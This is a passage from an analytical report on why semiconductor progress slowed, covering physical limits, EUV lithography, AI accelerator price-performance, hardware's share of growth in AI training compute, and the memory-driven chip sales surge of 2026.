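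Most companies now rent computing from cloud providers, so Coyle and Hampton also tracked the price of two popular Amazon services in Britain, adjusted for inflation and for better hardware. The price fell by more than 90% in about a decade, most steeply around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market. The decline has slowed since the mid-2010s.

### Do the dates fit a shortage of research?

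According to the growth equation, slower growth in research spending should slow chip progress only gradually. The effect should also be delayed, because research takes years to reach products. For example, Sematech began working with foreign companies on 300 mm wafers in 1995, and factories adopted them around 2002. If spending growth began to slow between 1995 and 2000, chips should have started to improve a little more slowly in the mid-2000s, then more slowly still.

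Clock speeds do not fit this pattern. They stopped rising within about a year, and much of the research behind the chips of 2004 dated from the 1990s, when the industry had plenty of money. Density also fits poorly, since it grew steadily until at least 2012. The long delay of Intel's next node came at roughly the right time, but it was a more abrupt slowdown than the growth equation predicts.

A lack of money could still have caused an abrupt break if companies had been spending whatever it took to meet their density targets. But then the richest companies should have kept meeting those targets the longest. Intel had the largest research budget in the industry and still fell behind TSMC, which spent much less.

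The best evidence that money mattered is that the industry never adopted 450 mm wafers, though no law of physics rules them out. The main obstacle seems to have been that equipment makers would have had to redesign nearly all their machines for a handful of customers. Intel's 2015 figures give a rough idea of the cost of not switching. From 2002 to 2012, its area per transistor shrank by 21% a year, but its cost per transistor fell by only 16% a year because processing became more expensive. Larger wafers might have recovered part of that five-percentage-point difference, but only towards the end of the period.

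### Physical limits

If physics was the cause, each measure should have slowed when it reached its own limit, whatever the industry was spending. The dates fit this explanation much better. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising in 2004, but transistors kept shrinking. Designers then used the extra transistors for more cores, until heat became a problem there too. Flamm cites a projection that by 2018 a chip might have to keep up to half of its cores switched off to avoid overheating.

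The slower decline in transistor costs also has a physical explanation. Manufacturers print circuits with light, and had been using a wavelength of 193 nm. By the 20 nm node, the finest patterns were too small to print in one exposure, so foundries began to print some layers in two. This takes more machine time per wafer, and chip designers started to complain at 20 nm that transistors were no longer getting cheaper.

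It has also been hard to predict when chips will reach physical limits. In 2016 some of Intel's engineers expected conventional transistors to stop shrinking within about five years, but TSMC has since moved to 3 nm and 2 nm. Constantin cites estimates that chips will reach the limits of both heat and printing around 2030. Even these limits depend partly on which materials and methods researchers develop by then.

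### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is an example of how research and physics interact. It took more than thirty years to get from its first demonstration to mass production. It uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of the wavelength used before. Almost every material absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes the light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second.

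In 1997 a group of companies led by Intel began paying American national laboratories to develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. They hoped to have machines in factories by the mid-2000s, but the light source remained too weak for years. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought a combined 23% of ASML, which makes the machines, and promised it about €1.4 billion for research on EUV and 450 mm wafers. EUV reached mass production in 2019, but the larger wafers did not.

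The industry therefore funded its most important research project, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, during some of its slowest years. But EUV was more than a decade late, so Intel designed its 10 nm node without it. Intel had to print the finest layers in several exposures, which contributed to the node's long delay.

It is hard to tell whether more money would have brought EUV sooner, because making the light source brighter required a series of inventions that depended on each other. Still, the companies evidently thought in 2012 that extra money would help.

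### Competition

Weaker competition would mainly affect prices. A company without a strong rival can keep the savings from cheaper transistors instead of passing them on, and it has less reason to release better chips quickly. So prices should fall more slowly when a rival weakens and faster when one recovers.

This fits Intel after 2010, when its main rival, AMD, had become much weaker and Intel was openly trying to raise its profit margins, partly through higher average selling prices. Intel reported in 2015 that its cost per transistor fell by 13 to 19% a year from 2010 to 2014, but according to Flamm, quality-adjusted prices fell by only about 3%. Higher margins may not explain the whole gap, because extra transistors no longer raised performance as much as before. AMD's rapid gains after 2016 also suggest that Intel had left room for improvement.

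Competition explains little outside prices and performance. Clock speeds stalled at both IBM and Intel, and Intel had a strong reason to avoid the delay that let TSMC overtake it. Three companies controlled 80 to 90% of the DRAM market by 2011, just as prices stopped falling. But memory makers were also telling investors then that smaller circuits were becoming harder to make, so the timing doesn't show how much each factor affected prices.

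### Did slower progress reduce demand?

Slower progress could instead have reduced sales and therefore the money for research, as in Thompson and Spanuth's fragmenting cycle. In that case, progress should have slowed before sales did.

At the start, the order was the opposite, since sales growth slowed in the late 1990s, while chips were improving unusually quickly.

Slower progress probably did hold back sales later, because people kept their PCs for longer once clock speeds had stalled and prices were falling more slowly. Companies also kept older factories in use for longer and even expanded production on 200 mm wafers, because many designs no longer gained enough from a newer node to justify the expense. The slow growth in research spending from 2008 to 2018 came too late to explain why clock speeds stalled or why processor prices stopped falling quickly. Research takes seven years or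 more to reach production, so most of the effect of that slow growth on chips would appear only after 2015, and some may still be to come.

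## How fast have AI chips improved, and how much of the growth in training compute do they explain?

The slowdown in CPUs after 2015 did not spread to AI accelerators. The cost of computing on CPUs fell by about 10% a year at best from 2015 to 2022, while the price-performance of AI accelerators has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Thompson and Spanuth expected this faster progress for uses of computing that get specialized chips. But hardware progress accounts for only about a quarter of the roughly fivefold annual growth in training compute, and higher spending accounts for most of the rest.

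### Operations per dollar and per watt

Epoch AI adds up the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides it by what buyers paid, in 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 chip models from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and two Chinese companies. To compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score.

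Price-performance rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while most buyers were still getting Nvidia's H100. It then roughly doubled each year as they switched to the next generation, Blackwell. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth over the whole period is 36 to 66%, and comparing just the first quarter of 2023 with the last quarter of 2025 gives about 40% a year.

Three years with only one change of chip generation are weak evidence of a trend. Over a longer period, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that performance per dollar has grown 32% a year since the early 2010s, doubling about every 2.5 years. That is close to the 30% a year that Pilz and colleagues found for the leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Anything from 30 to 50% a year is a reasonable estimate of recent hardware progress.

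Performance per watt has improved about as fast as performance per dollar, so a dollar of AI chips draws about as much power as it used to, and companies that double their spending on chips need roughly twice the electricity. Epoch AI reports that leading AI chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year. For entire supercomputers, including cooling, Pilz and colleagues estimate an improvement of 34% a year, almost all of it from better chips. They expect power to become the main limit on the largest systems. If it does, performance per watt will matter more than performance per dollar.

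### Three Nvidia chips compared

The table compares three of Nvidia's main AI chips. The first two prices come from Epoch AI, and the third is calculated from the performance per dollar in Epoch AI's sales data. The prices are not adjusted for inflation. The technical figures come from Nvidia and leave out the doubled speeds it advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

| | P100 (2016) | H100 (2022) | GB200 (2024) |
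|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,700 | $34,000 | about $37,000 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 19 trillion | 989 trillion | 2,500 trillion |
| The same, per dollar | 3.3 billion | 29 billion | 68 billion |
| The same, per watt | 0.07 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth, per second | 0.7 terabytes | 3.4 terabytes | 8 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar, per second | 128 megabytes | 99 megabytes | 216 megabytes |
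| Transistors | 15 billion | 80 billion | 208 billion |
| Shortest numbers at full speed | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |

From the P100 to the GB200, arithmetic per dollar improved about 21-fold. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second, less than doubled per dollar, and the H100 offered less of it per dollar than the P100. This limits training less than it limits other uses, because during training a chip can load part of a model once and apply it to thousands of pieces of text. A chip answering a single user has to load much of the model again for every word or so.

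Epoch AI says that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, but the figure in the table is only about nine. The larger figure matches Nvidia's specifications if one counts 8-bit operations on the H100 and 16-bit operations on the P100, which had no faster 8-bit mode for this kind of work. Both figures are correct, but only developers whose models tolerate 8-bit numbers get the larger gain.

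Measuring chips by peak operations per second can also miss improvements. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. This comparison covers running models, so it does not show that training improved as much.

### Where the extra speed came from

In 8-bit operations, the H100 is about 106 times as fast as the P100 is in 16-bit operations. Three factors multiply to give this:

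- The H100 has 5.2 times as many transistors. Its die, the piece of silicon that carries them, is a third larger, and they are 3.9 times as dense.
- Each transistor contributes about ten times as much 16-bit arithmetic, mostly because of matrix units.
- Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed.

Extra transistors, which came from both Moore's law and a larger die, account for only 35% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Better use of transistors accounts for 50% and shorter number formats for 15%.

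A matrix unit is a circuit that multiplies small grids of numbers in one step. An ordinary arithmetic unit needs an instruction for each multiplication or short row of multiplications, and handling those instructions takes energy and space on the chip. Nvidia introduced its first matrix units in 2017 with the V100. Each unit multiplied two four-by-four grids at once, which takes 64 multiplications. The V100 did 16-bit arithmetic six times as fast as the P100, but had only 38% more transistors.

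The next big gain came instead from adding transistors. The GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but it has 2.6 times as many transistors, so speed per transistor did not improve. Nvidia got most of the extra transistors by joining two large dies into one chip, and the rest by fitting more onto each die with a modified version of the same process node.

The GB300, which followed in 2025, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. By Epoch AI's figures, it delivers about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200. By Nvidia's specifications, its 4-bit arithmetic is 50% faster, but it is no faster with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. A developer who trains in 8-bit numbers would pay more for each chip without benefiting from that improvement.

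### Which gains can happen again?

Shortening the numbers that chips compute with is the clearest example of a gain that runs out. AI developers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and sometimes 4-bit ones, and each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shorten them further.

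Training can gain a little more speed from shorter number formats than that suggests, because many developers have not yet moved to the shortest ones. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that some recent Claude models were trained with 16-bit numbers. If so, moving to 8 bits could double their training speed on the same chips, and moving to 4 bits could double it again, provided the models still learned as well. Nesov also says that Nvidia's new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, rather than the usual two times, so developers who stay with longer formats will get less of the progress that Nvidia advertises.

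The gain from matrix units was also largely a one-time gain. Designers can make the units bigger or give them more of the chip, but they cannot replace the same general-purpose circuits with specialised ones twice. The comparison of the H100 with the GB200 suggests that this source of improvement had nearly ended by 2024.

Chipmakers can keep joining dies for longer. A lithography machine can print only a limited area in one exposure, so a single die cannot grow much beyond the size of the H100's. TSMC's chief executive said on an earnings call, reported by 张 in *台积电法说会*, that the company already mass-produces packages five times that limit and is developing versions nine and 14 times the limit. But two joined dies need about twice the silicon and power of one, so joining them makes a chip faster but improves price-performance only by saving on connections and other shared parts.

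Increasing transistor density is the most repeatable source of gains, as long as new process nodes keep arriving, and the one that a shortage of research money would hurt most. But it now adds less each year because wafer costs are rising and new nodes are arriving more slowly.

High-bandwidth memory can improve through taller stacks, more stacks per chip and faster connections. Faster links between chips also help, though they raise utilisation rather than peak speed. A system that already runs at 40% of its peak speed can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from better links and memory.

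Some of the progress in AI chips over the past decade therefore came from sources that cannot be used again. If two forms of specialisation, shorter numbers and matrix units, had contributed nothing after 2016, the H100 would have been about five times as fast as the P100 instead of 106 times. The H100 cost six times as much as the P100, but price-performance would not necessarily have fallen, because Nvidia would not have charged that much for the slower chip.

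### The buyer's price and the cost of making the chip

The price per operation can fall without chips becoming cheaper to make. In Epoch AI's data, the same H100 gave buyers 25% more performance per inflation-adjusted dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, because its price had dropped from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation had reduced the value of the dollar.

Profit margins also distort comparisons between companies. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on Epoch AI's scale, where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, and Nvidia's GB300 scores 2.3. Google did not sell these chips, so Epoch AI uses what Google paid its manufacturing partners, while the price of a GB300 includes Nvidia's profit. The scores therefore don't show that Google's chip is more than twice as well designed. For the same reason, the average improves whenever big cloud companies replace Nvidia chips with their own.

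A rough calculation suggests that margins matter a lot for the recent trend. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion of spending on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Their components cost about $22 billion in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Buyers therefore paid about $5.50 per dollar of components in 2024, but only about $3.75 in 2025.

The chips sold in 2025 had 3.1 times the total computing power of those sold in 2024. Computing power per dollar of components rose by about 30%, while computing power per dollar buyers paid rose by 91%. On these figures, more than half of the 91% rise came from a smaller markup over component costs.

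This probably overstates the change. The component figures cover four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon), while the sales figures also include Chinese chips. Companies also bought some components in late 2025 for chips they sold in 2026, which makes 2025's chips look more expensive to produce than they were. Even so, a gain of 30% a year is much closer to the long-run trend than 91% is. Progress from shrinking markups will also run out, since companies will not sell chips below cost for long.

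Memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in 2025, up from 52% in 2024. The logic dies, which contain the transistors that do the arithmetic, made up only 13 to 14%, or about $7 billion. That is less than 4% of what buyers paid for the chips.

If TSMC had given away the logic dies and Nvidia had passed on the whole saving, AI chips would have been about 4% cheaper. Denser transistors help mainly by letting designers put more arithmetic into a package whose memory, assembly and power supply cost about the same as before. Because logic dies make up so little of the price, AI companies could also afford much more expensive transistors. If a logic die doubled in price but did 30% more work, the whole chip would still be a better buy, provided the memory could keep up.

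The component costs include the suppliers' own profits. 张 reports that TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, so its production costs were about a third of its revenue. The price of an AI chip therefore includes at least two large markups, one from the foundry and one from the designer, and memory makers add their own. More competition could shrink the foundry's or the designer's markup, which would lower prices without any new technology.

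### Splitting the growth of training compute

Training compute equals hardware spending times price-performance times running time times utilisation. Growth factors that multiply cannot simply be divided into shares, but their logarithms add up, so each factor's share of the total is easy to calculate:

hardware progress's share = ln(yearly factor for price-performance) / ln(yearly factor for training compute)

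Suppose training compute grows fourfold each year and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.35 each year. Hardware progress then accounts for ln 1.35 / ln 4, or about 22%, of the growth in compute. The other factors together grow about threefold a year and account for the remaining 78%.

The latest figures give nearly the same answer. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year and price-performance grows 1.49-fold, so hardware progress accounts for 25% of the growth in training compute. Training costs, which include the cost of running the same chips for longer, grow 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute, even though the price-performance estimate starts in 2023 and the compute estimate in 2020.

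Both growth rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for growth in training compute is four- to sixfold a year. Across that range, hardware progress of 30 to 50% a year would explain 15 to 29% of the growth.

The supercomputer study makes it possible to separate running time from spending. From 2018 to 2024 the training compute of the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year, according to an estimate that Pilz and colleagues use. They also report that the duration of the ten largest training runs grew 1.4-fold a year. Their figures divide the growth as follows:

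| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the leading supercomputers | 1.9-fold | 45% |
| Running time | 1.4-fold | 23% |
| Price-performance, for 16-bit numbers | 1.32-fold | 19% |
| Everything else | 1.2-fold | 13% |

The last row is the growth that the other three rows don't explain. Part of it comes from some developers moving from 32-bit to 16-bit and then 8-bit training. The first and third rows miss the gain from these shorter numbers because they use 16-bit performance throughout. Another part arises because companies did nearly all of the largest training runs, and the performance of their supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for all leading supercomputers, including government-owned ones. If shorter numbers explain the whole row, hardware progress contributed 32% of the growth instead of 19%.

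Longer training runs account for nearly a quarter of past growth in training compute, but running time cannot keep growing at this rate for long. A 100-day run would grow to 140 days after one year and about 380 days after four. At that length, a developer would often do better to start later with newer chips and methods.

People sometimes use speed per chip for this calculation, which gives hardware a larger role. The leading supercomputers' chips became 1.6 times as fast each year, which puts hardware's share of the growth at ln 1.6 / ln 4.2, or 33%. But part of that increase came from buying more expensive chips, which is spending. The same problem arises with recent TPU sales. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that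 their total computing power doubled. The larger number of chips accounts for 72% of that growth and faster chips for 28%. Without prices, these figures do not show how much more Google got for its money.

Hardware progress explains more of the growth in the world's AI computing power than of the growth in training compute, because the total has been growing more slowly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The largest single data centre has doubled its capacity every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI finds, or about 3.3-fold a year. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold a year, the shares are:

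| What is growing | Growth per year | Share from hardware progress |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | 25% |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre | 3.3-fold | 34% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 44% |

Individual years differ widely from these averages. In Epoch AI's sales data, better price-performance explains only about 15% of the growth in computing power sold from 2023 to 2024, when spending tripled. From 2024 to 2025 it explains 57%, partly because of the smaller markups.

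The calculation is an accounting exercise and does not show what would have happened without hardware progress. If chips had stopped improving in 2020, companies might have invested less in AI, because the models they could afford to build would have been worse. In that case, hardware progress would also have caused some of the growth in spending. Or companies might have spent more to make up for the missing performance. The two effects cancel out if the elasticity of demand for computing is 1. The short-run estimate for language models is just above 1, which makes the simple split a reasonable first guess, though that estimate is weak evidence about investments on this scale.

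### Does training compute still grow fivefold a year?

Recent disclosures cast some doubt on the fivefold figure. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes the company's record of how well its models predict text before their final training stages. Kaplan also states in the post that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some of the most capable anywhere. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress, meaning training methods that get more out of the same compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports these remarks.

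The limit of 10²⁶ FLOP includes the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. backslashN quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less". But the word "most" allows exceptions, and Nesov points out that the statement is compatible with larger figures for Anthropic's biggest models. He considers 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a possible value for Claude Fable 5.0.

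A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is cheap by the standards of 2026. A GB200 running at 40% utilisation for 100 days performs about 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the run would need about 12,000 of them, which would cost roughly $430 million to buy. Anthropic could then use the same chips for several more years. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

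Hardware prices therefore did not stop Anthropic from using more compute for these models. Most of its compute must have gone elsewhere, such as to experiments, customers and larger models. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so cheaper chips can speed up progress even when final training runs stay small. They let researchers try more ideas, some of which become the better methods that Kaplan credits.

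According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because, at the time, more reinforcement learning brought larger gains than a bigger initial training run. OpenAI could not immediately scale up reinforcement learning to use as much compute as all of GPT-4.5's training.

The largest known training runs have also grown more slowly lately. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The highest estimate so far, reported by Our World in Data, is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The record therefore less than doubled in 14 months, whereas growth of fivefold a year would have raised it about 6.5-fold. But about half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading models, so a larger run could easily be missing.

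If training compute really is growing more slowly, hardware progress explains a larger share of its growth. If compute doubles each year, price-performance gains of 49% a year would account for 58% of that growth. Slower chip progress would then have a larger effect on training compute. But training compute would be less important for AI progress if developers are choosing smaller runs because better methods now give them more for their money.

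Total compute is a steadier measure of what AI companies can do than training compute, because it does not depend on how they divide their chips between training and other work. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If price-performance improved by 49% a year for both, their computing power grew about sixfold and 4.5-fold a year, and hardware progress explains 22% and 27% of that growth, close to the 25% for training compute.

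### How AI takes capacity from phones and computers

The number of AI chips can grow much faster than the chip industry because AI started with a small share of the industry's manufacturing capacity. If Nvidia gets TSMC wafers that would otherwise have gone to Apple, AI gains computing power even though TSMC makes no more wafers. In the breakdown of growth in training compute, this diversion counts as spending because AI companies pay for the capacity.

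Diversion has a limit, which is 100% of the capacity. How close AI is to that limit depends on the component. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used the following shares of world supply, according to Epoch AI:

| Component | Share used by the four AI chip designers |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, by value | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% |
| Logic dies at 3 to 5 nm | about 12% |

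CoWoS is TSMC's method of mounting logic dies and memory stacks side by side on one base. Almost nobody outside AI needs large amounts of CoWoS or high-bandwidth memory, so AI companies can get more of either only if suppliers expand production. Memory makers can do this partly by using production lines that would otherwise make ordinary memory for phones and computers. AI therefore still diverts memory production from other uses, though less directly, and this affects memory prices.

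AI used 12% of leading-edge wafers in 2025, so using all of them would multiply its wafer supply by about eight. Without new factories or better chips, that increase would sustain the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in AI computing power for only about 2.3 years.

AI's share of leading-edge chip capacity may already be rising quickly. The component figures imply that AI companies' spending on logic dies grew 2.4-fold, from about $3 billion in 2024 to $7 billion in 2025. If their use of wafers keeps growing at that rate and total leading-edge capacity grows by 20% a year, AI's share would double every year, reaching 24% in 2026, 48% in 2027 and 96% in 2028. Phone makers would probably outbid AI companies for some of those wafers well before 2028, so the actual share should rise more slowly in the later years.

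TSMC's 3 nm capacity is growing faster than 20% a year. It should grow from 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 a year later and 210,000 by mid-2027, according to the Korean news report *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026). Some of the increase comes from converting 5 nm equipment, which doesn't raise the two nodes' combined capacity. Despite the expansion, 3 nm and 2 nm wafers and CoWoS packaging were in short supply in the third quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Nvidia and Apple took most of the supply, and Amazon was getting more 3 nm capacity for its AI chips.

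Once AI has most of the leading-edge capacity, its computing power can grow only as fast as the number of wafers and the computing power per wafer combined. If those grew by 20% and 30% a year, for example, the total would grow by 56% a year, compared with 150% in recent years. Hardware progress would then account for more than half of the growth, but only because the number of wafers used for AI was growing more slowly than before.

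An individual AI developer can also increase its training compute by acquiring a larger share of the world's computing power or by using more of its own machines for a single model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share was rising. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, according to Pilz and colleagues. Using all of that capacity would allow a one-time tenfold increase in training compute, or about 17 months of growth at fivefold a year, but would leave the developer with fewer chips for experiments and customers.

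## Has the AI boom ended the slowdown?

After two decades of slow growth, chip sales are set to more than double in 2026. The slowdown in sales is over, at least for now. But nearly four fifths of the increase comes from memory chips, mostly because their prices have soared, and prices can fall. Research spending is also growing faster than it did in the 2010s. At the largest chip companies it rose by 17% in 2024, not far below the industry's rate before 2000, but sales are growing much faster.

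### Chip sales in 2026 and 2027

In a forecast updated around 1 December 2026, WSTS expects global semiconductor sales of $1.803 trillion in 2026, up 126.6%, and $2.599 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). The table breaks down the 2026 growth by chip type. Logic chips do computing and include AI accelerators. The 2025 figures are calculated from the forecast's growth rates.

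| Type of chip | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 ($ billion) | Growth | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 230 | 1,023 | 345% | 79% |
| Logic | 300 | 465 | 55% | 16% |
| Everything else | 266 | 315 | 18% | 5% |
| Total | 796 | 1,803 | 127% | 100% |

Sales of everything except memory should grow by 38%, as fast as the whole industry grew in 2000, at the peak of the internet boom. The AI boom has hardly affected sales of some kinds of chips. In the spring, WSTS expected sales of sensors to rise by 3.0% in 2026 and sales of optoelectronics, which includes LEDs, to rise by 2.7%, according to TelecomLead's *WSTS Raises Semiconductor Forecast*.

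The 2026 forecast is fairly safe because most of the year is over. EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026) reports sales of $702 billion in the first half, and Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026) reports $517.7 billion in the third quarter. To reach the forecast, fourth-quarter sales would have to be $584 billion, 13% more than in the third. October's sales were on course for that. SIA's three-month average rose by 5.9% from September, according to IT之家's *SIA & WSTS：全球半导体产业连续 20 个月扩张，10 月销售额环比增长 5.9%* (2026).

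The 2027 total is much less certain. In December 2025, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) predicted little more than half of the sales the industry now expects for 2026. In spring 2026, WSTS (2026) predicted 2027 sales of about $1.9 trillion, and it has since raised that forecast by $700 billion.

A single exceptional year makes a large difference to the average growth rate since 2000:

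| Period | Growth in chip sales per year |
|---|---|
| 1980–2000 | 16% |
| 2000–2020 | 4.0% |
| 2000–2025 | 5.7% |
| 2000–2026 | 8.8% |
| 2000–2027 (forecast) | 9.9% |

Memory prices explain only part of the recovery. If memory sales had stayed at their 2025 level, total chip sales would be about $1.01 trillion in 2026. Growth since 2000 would then average 6.4% a year, but growth since 2020 would still average 15%, close to the rate before 2000.

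The AI boom has not returned chip sales to their pre-2000 trend, either. If sales had kept growing by 16% a year after 2000, they would have reached about $10 trillion in 2026.

### Price or volume?

Most of the growth in chip sales in 2026 comes from higher prices rather than from companies selling more chips.

The area of silicon that chip factories buy is a rough measure of volume. Wafer makers shipped 13.1% more silicon in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to SEMI (2026), and SEMI reports a 7.4% rise for the second quarter. Shipments rose 10% over the first half of the year, while chip sales rose 102%, so revenue per square inch of silicon rose 84% in one year, from about $56 to $103. Walden Rhines had found that revenue per square inch stayed roughly constant over 25 years.

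The comparison isn't exact, because factories buy wafers months before they sell the finished chips, and more of the silicon now goes into expensive products. But TechInsights' *Dr. Strange-AI-Guys, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* gives a similar figure, with the market for integrated circuits growing by only 11% in constant dollars.

Claus Aasholm, founder of the research firm Semiconductor Business Intelligence, goes further. In Evertiq's *Growth surge masks structural strain in semiconductor market*, he says that the industry's use of materials is not growing at all, and that the industry cannot double in a short time without using more of them. The first claim is too strong, at least for silicon, because wafer shipments had already grown by 5.8% in 2025, according to SEMI. But wafer makers' revenue fell by 1.2% that year, so the companies that supply the silicon had not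 benefited from the boom in chip prices.

Rising memory prices explain most of the gap between sales and volume. In April, Gartner (2026) expected 2026 prices to rise by 125% for DRAM and by 234% for NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. It expected memory revenue to rise from $216 billion to $633 billion.

These forecasts imply that the amount of memory sold will grow little. IANS's *Global semiconductor revenue likely to touch $1.9 trillion in 2027* (2026) gives separate growth rates for DRAM and NAND, which imply that DRAM brought in roughly three quarters of memory revenue in 2025. Average memory prices would then rise about 2.5-fold and revenue 2.9-fold, so memory makers would sell only about 15% more memory. By August, Gartner (2026) had raised its forecast for 2026 memory revenue to $837 billion.

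A small shortage seems to have raised prices this much. Goldman Sachs estimates that supply in 2026 falls short of demand by 4.9% for DRAM, 4.2% for NAND and 5.1% for high-bandwidth memory, according to 驱动之家's *刷新历史纪录！全球芯片Q3销售额破3.47万亿元* (2026). These are the largest gaps since 2011. Memory makers need years to build a factory, and a company that has ordered AI accelerators at $37,000 each will pay a lot for the memory they need.

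Memory revenue is rising in 2026 because the same memory costs more, whereas in the virtuous cycle of Gordon Moore's time, revenue rose because chips got cheaper and people found new uses for them.

### When one chip does far more work

Malcolm Penn, an analyst at the research firm Future Horizons, thinks the boom is hollow because companies are not selling many more chips. *Today's chip boom won't last* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that AI chips may bring in a quarter to half of the industry's revenue but make up less than 1% of the chips sold.

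The number of chips is a poor measure of output, though. A GB200, with 208 billion transistors, counts as one chip, and so does a temperature sensor that costs a few cents. Replacing an H100 with a GB200 adds nothing to unit sales and raises the average selling price by 9%, from $34,000 to $37,000. But the GB200 does 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic, so the price per operation falls by 57%. Measured by computing power, sales of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025.

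This defence works for logic chips but not for most memory. A gigabyte of DRAM in a laptop does the same job as it did a year ago, so when its price doubles, the buyer pays more without getting more. High-bandwidth memory is a partial exception, because newer versions move data faster.

Expensive memory also offsets hardware progress directly, by raising the price of AI chips. In 2025, memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, or about 17% of what buyers paid for them. If memory prices rose by 125%, as Gartner predicted for DRAM in general, and chip designers passed on the whole increase, AI chips would cost about 21% more. That would undo six to nine months of hardware progress at the recent pace of 30 to 50% a year. The effect may well be smaller, since AI chip designers have large profit margins and could absorb part of the increase, and some customers reserve high-bandwidth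 memory years ahead.

A company can fund as much research with a dollar earned from a shortage as with a dollar earned from a better product. But the shortage ends once suppliers have built enough factories, and a company that expects this will hesitate to start research that takes ten years.

### Has research spending followed sales?

The year is not over, so nobody has a total for research spending in 2026. It has almost certainly grown much more slowly than sales. Chip companies spent $98.8 billion on research in 2023, and the 20 largest raised their spending by 17% in 2024. Suppose the whole industry has kept to that rate since 2023:

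| Year | Research spending ($ billion) | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 135 | 17% |
| 2026 | 158 | 9% |

Research intensity would fall by almost half in one year, to about where it was in the early 1980s. To keep it at 17%, companies would have to spend $306 billion in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. There are not enough experienced chip engineers for that, so if every company tried to hire them at once, much of the money would go to higher pay.

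Lower research intensity does not in itself slow progress, because progress depends on the amount of research, not its share of sales. If research spending grows by 17% a year and engineers' pay by 3%, research effort grows by about 13 to 14% a year, about twice the 6.8% that accompanied steady progress from 1971 to 2014.

The growth is very uneven. Between 2024 and the companies' latest financial years, Nvidia's research spending rose by 48% and Intel's fell by 17%, so their combined spending rose by only 11%. The figures come from two research firms that may count differently, but the direction of each change is clear.

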